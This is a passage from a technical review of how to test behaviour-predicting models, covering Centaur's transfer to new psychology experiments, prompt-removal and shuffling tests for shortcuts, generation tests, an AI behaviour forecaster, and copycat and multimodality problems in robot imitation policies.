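The new average adds less to the earlier evidence than it might seem to, because the list includes all nine of Centaur's earlier test experiments. It also includes several versions of the two-step task and many bandits, which are close to what Centaur trained on. Separate averages for near and far experiments would be more informative than a single average.

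The study's main finding is that the further training used to turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant made models in the Qwen3, Llama and Olmo families worse at predicting people. The average drop was a $d$ of 0.11 for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models, and in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. A fine-tuned predictor should therefore be compared with a base model, since an assistant is easier to beat.

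Binz and colleagues also tested whether describing the participant improves predictions. They put facts such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis before the record of what the person did. The effect on predictions was between −0.02 and 0.02, so for these models the facts added almost nothing to the record.

### Eighteen new experiments, one at a time

Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and tested them on 18 experiments from Psych-201. Eight of the models, five from the Qwen3 family and three from Llama, can read equally long records and are therefore the easiest to compare. These are average losses in nats:

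| | Familiar experiments | 18 new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight matched models | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| Worst of the eight | 0.537 | 1.033 |
| Spread | 0.028 | 0.244 |
| Best model without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat it | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The models scored nearly the same on familiar experiments. Making a Qwen3 model ten times larger improved its loss by 0.014 on those experiments and by 0.104 on the new ones. Someone who chose a model by its score on new participants in familiar experiments would see little reason to prefer the larger one, even though it transfers much better to new experiments.

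The result of three out of fourteen partly reflects model size, because the best untuned model has 14 billion parameters and is much larger than most of the fine-tuned models. Each of the eight matched models improved on its own base model in the new experiments, by about 0.08 to 0.12 nats on average. The average gain on familiar experiments was 0.188 nats, so roughly half of the gain carried over to the new ones.

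The 18 experiments also differ greatly in how new they are. Their individual results show this better than the average:

| New experiment | Similar task in training | Range over the eight models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring or exploiting slot machines | Bandits | 0.26–0.28 | 0.69 |
| Another two-step task | Two-step tasks | 0.46–0.49 | 0.69 |
| Naming colours despite a conflicting word (Stroop) | None close | 0.15–0.85 | 1.10 |
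| Interpreting what a speaker means | None close | 0.76–1.49 | 1.39 |
| Checking arithmetic | None close | 0.66–0.72 | 0.69 |

On the first two tests, the models are as hard to distinguish as on familiar data. On the others, they range from good to worse than guessing, and in arithmetic seven of the eight are slightly worse than guessing. Fine-tuning could even make a model worse, as on the Stroop task, where the loss of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 0.28 to 0.63.

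Five of the 18 experiments account for about three quarters of the gap in average loss between the best and worst of the eight models. In two of those five, participants give a number on a scale instead of making a choice, which makes the losses several times larger than the rest. The selection of experiments can even change which model comes first. Averaged over all 18, Centaur's loss is 0.82, worse than the 0.79 of the fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. For the 15 experiments with a fixed set of options, Oh and Gobet instead measured each model's progress from guessing towards perfect prediction, and Centaur leads by 0.46 to 0.45.

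The separate results also give a rough idea of $\tau$. For the largest Qwen3 model, the gain from fine-tuning ranged from 0 to 0.30 nats over the 18 experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.08 and an average of 0.08 (standard error about 0.02). A tester who had run only one of these experiments could have concluded that fine-tuning does nothing, or that it helps nearly four times as much as it does on average.

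Oh and Gobet also varied the amount of training data, but only by leaving out participants, and they kept all 160 experiments. Each doubling of the data helped the largest model less than the one before, with gains of 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats on familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet suggest varying the number of experiments as well. This would be more informative, because in the regression tests of Raventós and colleagues, adding tasks had a different effect from adding data for the same tasks.

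Neither collection tracks the same person across experiments, so researchers can't use them to test whether a model given someone's choices in a gambling task can predict how that person will learn or cooperate.

### When the predicted agent is an AI system

A tester who wants to predict an AI system has the advantage of being able to run it again to find out what it would have done. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) used this to train what they call a Behavior Forecaster. It reads one output of a reasoning model, including the written reasoning, and predicts either how likely the model is to repeat its answer if run again or how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. To get the true values, Levy and colleagues ran the model ten times on each prompt and, for the second forecast, ten times on each version with a part removed.

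The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and the forecaster started from a copy of its weights. The prompts came from three data sets, FEVEROUS (factual claims), RuleTaker (logic puzzles) and TreeCut (math word problems). The scores are Spearman correlations, where 1 means the forecasts put the cases in the right order and 0 means no relation.

In the nearer test, the forecaster was trained on the non-numerical claims in FEVEROUS and then tested, without further training, on the numerical ones. It scored 0.565 on dependence on the prompt and 0.311 on repeated answers. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same outputs but none of this training, scored 0.463 and 0.173, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.322 and 0.223. Some of what the forecaster learned carried over to a new kind of claim, at least within one data set.

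The further test held out a whole data set. Levy and colleagues report scores before and after fine-tuning on the held-out data for at most about 600 steps:

| Held-out data set | Dependence on prompt, before | After | Repeated answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.242 | 0.539 |
| RuleTaker | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| TreeCut | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.118 | 0.193 |

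Only the "before" columns test transfer to unfamiliar data. Once the forecaster has trained on a data set, testing it on new prompts from that set is like testing it on new participants in a familiar experiment. If the extra steps used the same batch size as the main training, 600 of them would cover up to 19,200 examples. The "after" scores therefore measure how well the forecaster can adapt with some data from the new set. Comparing it with a forecaster trained for only the 600 steps would show how much the earlier training contributes to that adaptation.

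Before the extra training, the forecaster's predictions of dependence on the prompt transferred moderately well. Its ranking for repeated answers was no better than chance on RuleTaker and weak on the other two. A single transfer score would have hidden this difference.

There are few held-out types here as well, with three data sets and one main target model. In another test, the forecaster predicted whether a hint in the prompt had changed the answer, and after adapting to this task it reached a correlation of 0.800 on 610 outputs. Those outputs came from 122 original claims and two held-out ways of wording the hint, so the sample size for generalization to new wordings is two. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how well their forecasters generalize to substantially different tasks, and say a stronger test would need a much broader pool of training tasks.

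## Removing information to check for shortcuts

A model can score well on new people or new tasks by using a shortcut, a way of predicting that doesn't use the information the task requires. Suppose a model accurately predicts the behaviour of reciprocators, who copy their partner's last move 90% of the time. To check whether its accuracy depends on the copying rule, the tester can delete the partner's moves from the records and run the model again. If the loss hardly changes, the original score was no evidence that the model had learned the rule, because it can score about as well without seeing the moves being copied. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) gives an example from reading tests. The option "All above choices are correct" is often the right answer, so language models fine-tuned on these tests learn to pick it even when it is wrong.

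How much the loss should rise depends on what else is in the record. If the partner cooperates at random half the time, the reciprocator's own past moves don't help predict its next one. The best possible loss is then 0.325 nats with the partner's moves and 0.693 without them, the same as guessing. If the partner instead repeats their own last move 95% of the time, the reciprocator also repeats its own in about 79% of rounds. A rule that predicts a repeat with that probability has a loss of 0.52 nats, which is nearly half of the possible improvement over guessing, without using any of the partner's moves.

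A model that uses the partner's moves perfectly could still use the same rule when they are removed. A good score on records without the partner's moves therefore weakens the original score as evidence, but it doesn't show that the model ignores those moves when they are available.

### What to remove, and what to compare it with

Oh and Gobet divide the record of an experiment into four channels: the instructions, the stimuli (what the participant saw, including on the current trial), the feedback after each choice, and the past choices. In a repeated game, the rules are the instructions, and the partner's moves and the payoffs are the feedback. The test then has four steps:

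1. Measure the model's loss on the intact records.
2. Remove one channel at a time, then several together.
3. Mask the content of a channel but keep its format, for instance by replacing "50 points" with "some points".
4. Score simple baselines on the same records.

To compare experiments with different numbers of options, Oh and Gobet use the share of the model's gain over guessing that survives, which they call retention:

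$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{stripped}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options. Retention is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing. The repetition rule for the reciprocator has a retention of 0.48.

Useful baselines include the person's own choice frequencies so far, a table of how often each choice follows each other choice, and a rule that repeats the last choice with a fixed probability $r$. The tester should estimate $r$ from the training data. With $k$ options, and the remaining probability spread evenly over the others, the repetition rule's loss is

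$$-r\ln r-(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{k-1}$$

If people on the three-armed bandit picked the same machine as last time in 89% of rounds, this rule would have a loss of 0.42, the same as Centaur's. Without knowing the actual repetition rate, we can't tell how much of Centaur's score on this task requires more than this rule. Such a rule can still fail when it has to produce a whole sequence of choices by itself. Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) distinguish this ability from predicting the next choice.

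### Centaur without the task

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, were the first to run this kind of test on Centaur. They deleted the explanation of the task and every payout from a bandit task, which left little more than the choices. They also deleted the cues from a judgement task in which people use several cues to estimate a value, so Centaur received only a series of numbers. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models.

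Xie and Zhu also did the reverse, keeping the task complete but deleting the person's earlier choices. Centaur then had to predict each decision separately, and it underperformed on these tasks. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from patterns linking a person's successive choices. This fits the two experiments in which Centaur lost its lead without the participant's other choices.

Liu and Ding thought Centaur might still have worked out the task from the text that Xie and Zhu left in. In December 2025 they published a test with three conditions:

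- No instructions: Centaur received the record of trials, including stimuli and feedback, but not the description of the task.
- Choices only: Centaur received nothing but the sequence of keys that the person had pressed.
- Misleading instruction: a command to answer J every time replaced the real instructions, and the record of trials stayed the same.

The tests covered the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. With no instructions, and with the misleading instruction, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, and it beat Llama with a full prompt on two. Given only the choices, it beat the cognitive models on two. But on every task, Centaur predicted significantly better with the intact prompt than with any of the three altered ones.

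Liu and Ding showed these comparisons in a plot without listing the losses. Oh and Gobet later reran Centaur on the same tasks under similar conditions. Their closest equivalent to choices only also includes a line listing the valid keys. These are the losses in nats:

| Task | Full prompt | No instructions | Choices and valid keys | Cognitive model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with 30 options, where neighbours pay similarly | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
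| Judgement from several cues | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Gardening (accept or reject a tree) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Learning several related tasks | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

The gardening task shows why a cognitive model is a poor baseline here. Given only the choices, Centaur does no better than guessing, yet it still beats the cognitive model by a wide margin because that model is worse than guessing. With only the choices, Centaur keeps about half of its gain over guessing on the bandit task and on the related tasks, a quarter on the judgement task, and none on the gardening task.

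The rerun is an imperfect substitute for the original. On gardening, for example, it gives a loss of 0.49 with the full prompt, while Binz and colleagues reported 0.38. Removing the instructions also doesn't worsen performance on gardening in the rerun, although Liu and Ding found a significant decline.

### Ignoring an instruction and ignoring the task

Liu and Ding argue that a model which understood the task should fall to about chance without instructions or with choices only. That standard is too strict for predicting behaviour, because past choices carry information about a person, as they do for the reciprocator with a steady partner. Removing the instructions also leaves most of the information about the task. The gardening records still give each tree's leafiness and branchiness, the garden, the person's choice and the points. A careful reader could work out from a few dozen trials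 that the person is learning which trees grow best in each garden.

Results from the misleading instruction are hard to interpret because even a model that understood the command to press J perfectly should soon disregard it. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant does next, and the participants in these records had followed the real instructions. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the participant obeying the command, and an obedient participant slips once in a thousand trials. Someone doing the real task might press another key half the time. After one such press, the probability that the participant is obeying should fall to about 17%, and after two, to 0.04%. On the judgement task the answers are numbers, so the first answer already contradicts the command.

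A better version of this test would score only the first choice, before the record contradicts the instruction. Liu and Ding's result is still a fair warning to anyone who wants to use Centaur to predict how people would respond to changed instructions. *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, an article in Live Science, describes the command as "Please choose option A" and says that Centaur kept giving correct answers. But in the published test the letter was J, and the score measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct.

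*Centaur: A model without a theory* instead argues that Centaur behaves implausibly under absurd instructions because nothing limits it to what human minds can do. So following every instruction exactly wouldn't make Centaur a good model of people either.

Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no reply by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who wasn't involved in either study, told Live Science that the test didn't refute the wider research programme, because it covered four tasks and Centaur still performed best with the intact prompt. He said the test had, however, shifted the burden of proof.

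The closest thing to a reply is Centaur's gain on the new experiments in Psych-201, which Binz and colleagues reported with Zhu as a co-author. This gain shows that Centaur learned more than accidents in its training experiments. But it doesn't rule out the shortcut that Xie and Zhu proposed, because a tendency to repeat choices would also carry over to a new bandit task.

### Masking the content but keeping the format

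In August 2026, Oh and Gobet ran the broadest of the three experiments, to separate two versions of the shortcut explanation. In the first, the model needs only the past choices to reach its full accuracy. In the second, it also relies on the recurring layout of stimulus, choice and feedback, but not on their content. To test the second version, they replaced the details with placeholders, so that a gardening trial became "You see a tree. You press J and get some points."

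The paper gives the number of experiments as both 27 and 32, and both are correct. Of 46 test experiments, 32 allow this kind of removal. In most of the memory tasks, for instance, masking the words to be remembered would destroy the task itself. Five of the 32 mix response formats or ask for numbers on a scale, so they have no single guessing baseline. The retention figures come from the other 27. These are averages over the eight matched models from Oh and Gobet's earlier comparisons:

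| What the model receives | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Valid keys, choices and layout, with the content masked | −0.12 |
| Valid keys and choices | −0.26 |

The abstract says this masking destroys 75.7% of the learned information. That figure is the content's share of the fall from 1.00 to −0.26. The instructions account for 12.5% of the fall and the layout for 11.7%. Masking the content lowers retention by 0.96, which is 96% of the original gain over guessing. The shares also depend on the order of removal. The instructions seem to matter little partly because the stimuli and feedback are still there to replace them, and they might matter more if the stimuli and feedback had been removed first.

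The average below chance is misleading, though, because a few experiments produce it. With only the choices and valid keys, the eight models were still at or above chance in 20 of the 27. Oh and Gobet also list Centaur's own losses, from which one can work out its retention in each experiment:

| Experiment | No instructions | Content masked | Choices and valid keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa gambling task (four card decks) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
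| Columbia card task (turn over cards or stop) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gardening | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Choosing between options with several attributes | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Two-step task (2016 version) | 0.8 | −2.3 | −2.5 |

The large negative values on the two-step task come from how the guessing baseline is defined. Participants see one of two pairs of spaceships each day, so the baseline assumes a choice between two keys, which gives a loss of 0.69. But masking hides which pair is shown, so the model has to spread its prediction over four keys, and guessing among four gives a loss of 1.39. Centaur's loss with the content masked is 1.18, which is worse than the two-key baseline but better than guessing among four.

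Something similar probably happened in an experiment on learning from rewards, where the loss rose from 0.50 to 2.07, about the loss from guessing among eight keys. That experiment's retention of about −7 is enough alone to pull Centaur's average below zero. The median retention is just under 0.5 with the content masked and about 0.2 with only the choices and valid keys.

Oh and Gobet are right that past choices aren't enough. In all 32 experiments, Centaur predicted worse from the choices and valid keys than from the full prompt. But the results support Xie and Zhu for many bandit and card tasks, where a person's earlier choices preserve much of the gain, though not for gardening or for options with several attributes, where the right answer changes from trial to trial and the stimuli are essential. Averaging over all the tasks hides this difference.

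### Stripped records are unfamiliar too

A drop in the score can also mean that the altered record confused the model. On the Iowa gambling task, Centaur did worse when only the instructions were removed than when the stimuli and feedback were masked as well. The eight smaller models showed the same pattern on that task and one other. In two further experiments, the smaller models did better when the trial descriptions were removed than when the content of those descriptions was masked. Oh and Gobet suggest that a model may mistake "some points" for a real value, or interpret the trials as a different task when the instructions are missing.

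A removal test is more convincing when the score stays high than when it drops sharply. A high score shows that the remaining information is enough for the model to do the task, whereas a sharp drop may occur because useful information was removed or because the altered prompt is unlike anything in training.

Training a second model on stripped records would separate the effect of the missing information from that of the unfamiliar format. Liu and Ding, like Oh and Gobet, changed only the input to a trained model. Suppose a predictor's loss on records of reciprocators is 0.33 nats when they are intact and 0.80 when the partner's moves are removed. If a model trained without those moves has a loss of 0.50, the missing moves account for about 0.17 nats of the increase and the unfamiliar format for the other 0.30. Without a second model, the tester can replace the partner's moves with those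 from another game, which keeps the format normal. If the forecasts stay the same, the model isn't using the partner's moves.

### Shuffling the order of the trials

Shuffling the earlier trials also keeps the content familiar, because it changes only their order. Oh and Gobet used two experiments that differ in how order should matter. In the first, 768 people saw sets of three objects and picked the odd one out. The sets were independent and there was no feedback, so the order of the earlier trials shouldn't affect the forecast for the next one. In the second, 1,295 people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so shuffling produces a sequence the experiment could not have generated.

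For each prediction, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the model's probabilities varied. The fine-tuned models' probabilities barely changed on the odd-one-out task but did change on the reward task, as they should.

Neither result would mean much alone, because a model that ignored all earlier trials would also be unaffected by their order, and one that repeated the last choice would be affected on both tasks. Together, the results rule out a single shortcut that the models apply to every task, but not a separate shortcut for each experiment, because both experiments were in the training data. Oh and Gobet found only one suitable task with independent trials, so the evidence that the models ignore order when it is irrelevant comes from a single task.

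The same limit applies to the prompt-removal results, since all of those experiments were familiar too. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, tested predictors of human judgements built on language models and found that they often relied on accidental patterns that standard validation missed. Under new experimental conditions, some predictions even reversed the true relationship. A model may therefore use the stimuli in the experiments it trained on, but use them wrongly in a new one. To check for this, the tester has to repeat the removals on the held-out types. For example, if a model predicts the contrarian equally well without the partner's moves, its success is not evidence that it recombined anything.

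## Letting the model generate behaviour

A rule that repeats a person's last choice can predict them well, because when the person switches, the record includes the new choice by the next trial. In a generation test, the record contains only the model's own actions and their results. The model starts with an empty record, picks an action, receives the result, adds both to the record and repeats this until the game ends. Psychologists call this an open-loop simulation, while roboticists usually call it a closed-loop rollout.

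### A good score with the wrong behaviour

Suppose a person plays two slot machines for 100 trials. Machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 pays out 20% of the time, until the rates swap after trial 50. The person switches machines five times and spends 90 trials on the better one. A model that repeats the last choice with probability 0.95 has a loss of

$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.20$$

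nats per trial, far better than guessing.

When the same model generates its own choices, it also switches about five times in 100 trials, but the payouts don't affect when it switches. It plays the worse machine as often as the better one, so it wins about 50% of the time, while the person wins about 74%.

A model that had learned the person's real rule wouldn't score much better at prediction. Suppose two losses in a row happen ten times, and four of the five switches come right after them. A model that gave switching a probability of 0.4 on those ten trials and 1 in 90 on the others would have an average loss of 0.12. The trials that reveal the rule are too few to change the average much. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran a fitted repetition rule on a task like this one. It predicted most trials reasonably well, but when it generated choices,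 it didn't adapt to the swap.

Researchers who train cars and robots to imitate people call this the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. A policy (a model that chooses actions) that repeats the driver's last action is right at every step except the one where the light turns green, but a car it controls never moves. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), the copycat brakes late or not at all for a pedestrian in the road. Giving a policy a longer history of observations can lower its loss on held-out demonstrations and still make it drive worse, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) also describes.

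Wen and colleagues checked for copying by training a second network to predict each action from the nine before it. On a simulated humanoid, this network's squared error was 0.693 for the expert's actions but only 0.018 for the imitator's, so the imitator's actions were much more predictable from its past actions than the expert's were. A tester can run the same check on a behaviour predictor by comparing its generated records with human ones. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still describes copying as a significant challenge. One remedy it discusses is hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

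Generated records can also go wrong because small errors build up. One uncharacteristic action becomes part of the record, changes the next forecast and can lead to situations that never occurred in training. A model can therefore fail a generation test even if it forecasts well on every record a real player would produce.

### Looking at single runs

In the two-type example, where training players cooperate either 90% or 10% of the time, generating behaviour can show whether a model has learned the types separately. Before the first move, a model that has learned both types gives cooperation a probability of 50%. If it cooperates, that action is added to the record and raises the next forecast to 82%. After a few rounds, its own actions have usually determined which type it plays, so about half the runs end up near 90% cooperation and the other half near 10%.

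A model that has blended the types produces runs near 50%. The average over many runs is 50% in both cases, so the tester has to look at the distribution. These are the results for four simple models over 100 rounds:

| Model | Loss on the two training types | Average over runs | Cooperation in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned both types | 0.33 | 50% | About 90% or about 10% |
| Expects any fixed rate, all equally likely | 0.35 | 50% | Anything from 0% to 100%, equally often |
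| Uses only the last action | 0.47 | 50% | Usually 39% to 61% |
| Always forecasts 50% | 0.69 | 50% | Usually 45% to 55% |

The first two rows show the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Their losses are almost the same, but their runs look completely different. The third model forecasts an 82% chance of cooperation after a cooperation and 18% after a defection, the best it can do with so little memory. It gets more than half of the possible improvement over guessing, but its runs keep drifting from one type to the other and resemble neither.

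The tester also needs enough runs to see each type. If both types are equally likely, ten runs will all show the same type only about once in 500 tests. If a type makes up 10% of the training players, the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Starting from an empty record only shows which players the model can produce. To test how the model treats a particular new player, the tester can give the model that player's real record and let it continue, as Aswadi and colleagues did with coin tosses. If the model continues a long record of the 60% player at about 90% cooperation in nearly every run, it has picked the nearest type.

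### How the model's forecast becomes an action

These results assume that the tester draws each action with the probability the model gave it, which for a language model means sampling at a temperature of 1. Another common method is to always take the most likely action. A perfect model of the 60% player would then cooperate in every round. In the two-type example, if the first forecast were even slightly above 50%, every run would show 100% cooperation and the defecting type would disappear, while the repetition rule would never switch.

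Lower temperatures have a similar but milder effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares its probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so a forecast of 60% becomes 69% and one of 90% becomes 99%. A model that never forecasts above 90% could then produce runs much like those of the 98% player, and a tester could mistake this for extrapolation.

Taking the mean is possible only when actions are numbers, such as a steering angle or a sum of money. If half the players in a game contribute nothing and the other half contribute 10, the mean is 5, an amount nobody gave. Feeding that 5 back into the record gives the model an input that was not in its training data.

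### Centaur as a simulated participant

Binz and colleagues ran generation tests on Centaur in three experiments. The first was the horizon task, in which participants make four instructed choices between two slot machines and then either one or six free choices. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78, both with a standard deviation of 2.9. A statistical test supported the claim that the two averages differ by less than 3 points (p = 0.02), a fairly generous margin because it is about one standard deviation among people. Centaur also explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

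The second experiment, the two-step task, gives stronger evidence against averaging. Participants can either repeat choices that led to treasure or use their knowledge of which spaceship usually goes to which planet. Binz and colleagues estimated how much each run relied on the second method. The distribution had two peaks for people and also for Centaur, with some runs using one method, some the other and some a mix. A model that had learned only the average participant would have produced a single peak in the middle.

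In the third experiment, participants had to predict the choices of either people or an artificial agent in four economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the agent, and the original human participants had shown the same pattern.

It's less clear how much of this depends on Centaur's training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested other language models that were given information about the structure of the two-step task but weren't trained on it. They fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Human-like results on this task are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from human choices.

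Namazova and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about Centaur from three tasks of their own. The first was the game with two slot machines and a swap after trial 50. They compared Centaur and Llama 3.1 70B against synthetic data from a simple learning formula, which moves its estimate of a machine's value part of the way towards each new payout. Centaur predicted the formula's choices better than Llama did. But when both models generated choices, Llama's runs looked more like the formula's, and Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap.

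Centaur's single runs explain that weak average. In some, it settled on machine 1 after a few trials and kept choosing it even after it became the worse machine. In others, it chose machine 1 between 40% and 60% of the time, as if at random. The runs that never switched fit Xie and Zhu's proposal that Centaur relies partly on repeating past choices. The data came from a formula, so this experiment doesn't directly compare Centaur with people, but people normally reverse their choices a few trials after such a swap.

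The second task was the horizon task, this time with human data. People pass up the better-looking machine more often when they have six free choices, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised cognitive model, but its own choices didn't show this effect. They also didn't improve over the six free choices as people's did.

This result is compatible with the similar earnings that Binz and colleagues reported, because a model can earn a normal amount without changing its behaviour when the horizon changes. It is harder to reconcile with their finding that Centaur explores about as much as people. The two teams measured exploration differently, one with a fitted parameter and the other with the share of best choices. Neither result shows which measure is right.

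The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out from feedback which rule applies and when it has changed. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did. A specialised model did better at both prediction and generation, but it had a large advantage because Namazova and colleagues had fitted it to 80% of the participants in the same experiment.

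Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of statistics, and a poor choice can mislead. On average, the repetition rule matches both the person's switch rate and the share of trials spent on each machine, and only its winnings show that it behaves differently. It helps to compare several statistics and to decide in advance how closely the model must match the person.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) used a similar test on simple models fitted to players' choices. It ran each model on its own generated history and compared three statistics with the players' data: how often the model chose to work, how often it switched and its average payoff. Differences of up to 0.05 counted as a match. For two groups of players, the model that fitted best failed this test. Its rate of working slowly rose, while the players' rate stayed near zero.

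### Why imitation can steer between two good routes

Averaging is more dangerous for robots, because an average of two safe movements may be unsafe. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half pass it one metre to the right. Many robot policies train by minimising the squared difference between their action and the demonstrated one. If the policy always goes left, its squared error is 0 for half the demonstrations and 4 for the rest, an average of 2. If it drives straight into the obstacle, its squared error is always 1. Training therefore favours the collision. In general, the action with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the demonstrated actions in that situation:

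$$\pi(o) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid o]$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes and $a$ is the action. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from rewards instead of demonstrations. Between goals in opposite directions, a policy that could represent only one bell curve of actions barely moved.

A mixture policy avoids this by producing several bell curves, each with its own weight:

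$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

The mixture policy is trained to maximise the probability of the demonstrated actions, so one curve can sit on the left route and another on the right, with almost no probability in between. To act, the policy samples a curve according to the weights, then samples an action from that curve. Using the mean of the whole mixture would cause the collision again, because the mean can fall between the two routes.

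Diffusion policies don't need a fixed number of curves. During training, the network receives demonstrated actions with random noise added and learns to predict that noise. To act, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At first, the action is too noisy to clearly favour either route, so the best prediction points towards the average of the two. As the noise shrinks, the partly cleaned action lies closer to one route, and the prediction shifts to that side. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different routes.

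### Whether diffusion policies keep several routes

In practice, diffusion policies often end up using only one of the routes they were trained on. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. They started the block half a turn away from its target, so that turning it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well, and paired every training demonstration with its mirror image. They then trained ten policies and ran each 50 times. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its more frequent direction, and eight of the ten policies never used the other.

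The preferred direction varied between policies. Someone who ran each policy once and pooled the results would probably have seen both directions and concluded that each policy had kept both. A run-by-run test therefore needs many runs of each trained model, as well as several trained models.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the ideal noise-removal step directly from the demonstrations, and this produced both routes about equally often, so the method itself doesn't cause the imbalance. The trained networks had learned too weak a response to the small differences that separate the two routes. Those differences are hard to learn when actions and noise are paired at random, because similar noisy inputs can come from either route. Pairing each action with nearby noise during training made the less common route 6 to 14.6 times more frequent on three simulated tasks with two routes.

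If diffusion policies often follow one route, their ability to represent several can't be the main reason they succeed. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Much Ado About Noising* on 28 benchmarks, using flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion policies. On artificial data with two correct actions for the same situation, flow policies learned both, while squared-error policies produced an action in between. But on most of the robot benchmarks, squared-error policies did about as well as flow policies when both used the same network design.

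Pan and colleagues then replaced each flow policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. If the samples had covered two separate routes, averaging them should have caused many failures, but success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task. They also trained both kinds of policy on a demonstrator that always did the same thing in the same situation. The flow policies' lead shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so something other than multiple routes must explain at least part of it. They attribute the lead to flow policies computing each action in several steps, with noise and a training target at each step. A two-step policy built on this idea performed about as well as the flow policies, although it wasn't trained to represent a range of actions.

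They also found that on Tool-Hang, one flow policy succeeded 36% of the time when it computed each action in one step and 58% of the time when it used nine, although its error on held-out demonstrations was the same. In a simulated kitchen, policies that always give the same action for the same observation completed tasks in about as many different orders as flow policies did. The variety in these deterministic policies came from differences in the situations they met. A test of whether a model has several behaviours available in one situation therefore has to keep the starting situation fixed and change only the random draws.

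Another possibility is that diffusion policies mainly look up stored actions. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a robot to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They then put the cup between those places and compared the robot's movement with the training movements:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{distance from the new movement to the nearest training movement}}{\text{distance from that training movement to the second nearest}}$$

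A score of 0.5 means the robot moved halfway between two training movements, and 1 means it replayed one exactly. The robot's movements closely matched one of the nearest demonstrations, with no sign of interpolation. Even when shown a picture of a cat or a dog, the robot replayed a movement from training. For comparison, He and colleagues also built a policy that explicitly looks up the closest training image and replays its actions. On small data sets, this policy did as well as the diffusion policy and ran about 300 times faster.

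Lookup doesn't explain every success. Pan and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour policy on Tool-Hang, and it succeeded at most 12% of the time, far below flow policies. But it averaged the actions of five neighbours, so its failure is weaker evidence about a policy that replays the actions of a single neighbour.

The amount and layout of the training data probably explain much of the difference. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, point out that a normal recording contains only one action for each exact situation, even if the demonstrator could have acted differently. They built an artificial task with four equally good kinds of action and trained policies on 1,000 examples, arranged in three ways. The policy trained on one action for each of 1,000 situations learned one kind of action per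 situation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 hardly helped it find the others. The policy trained on 100 actions for each of 10 situations used all four kinds about equally. Both policies mostly reproduced stored actions, but the second had more to choose from in each situation.

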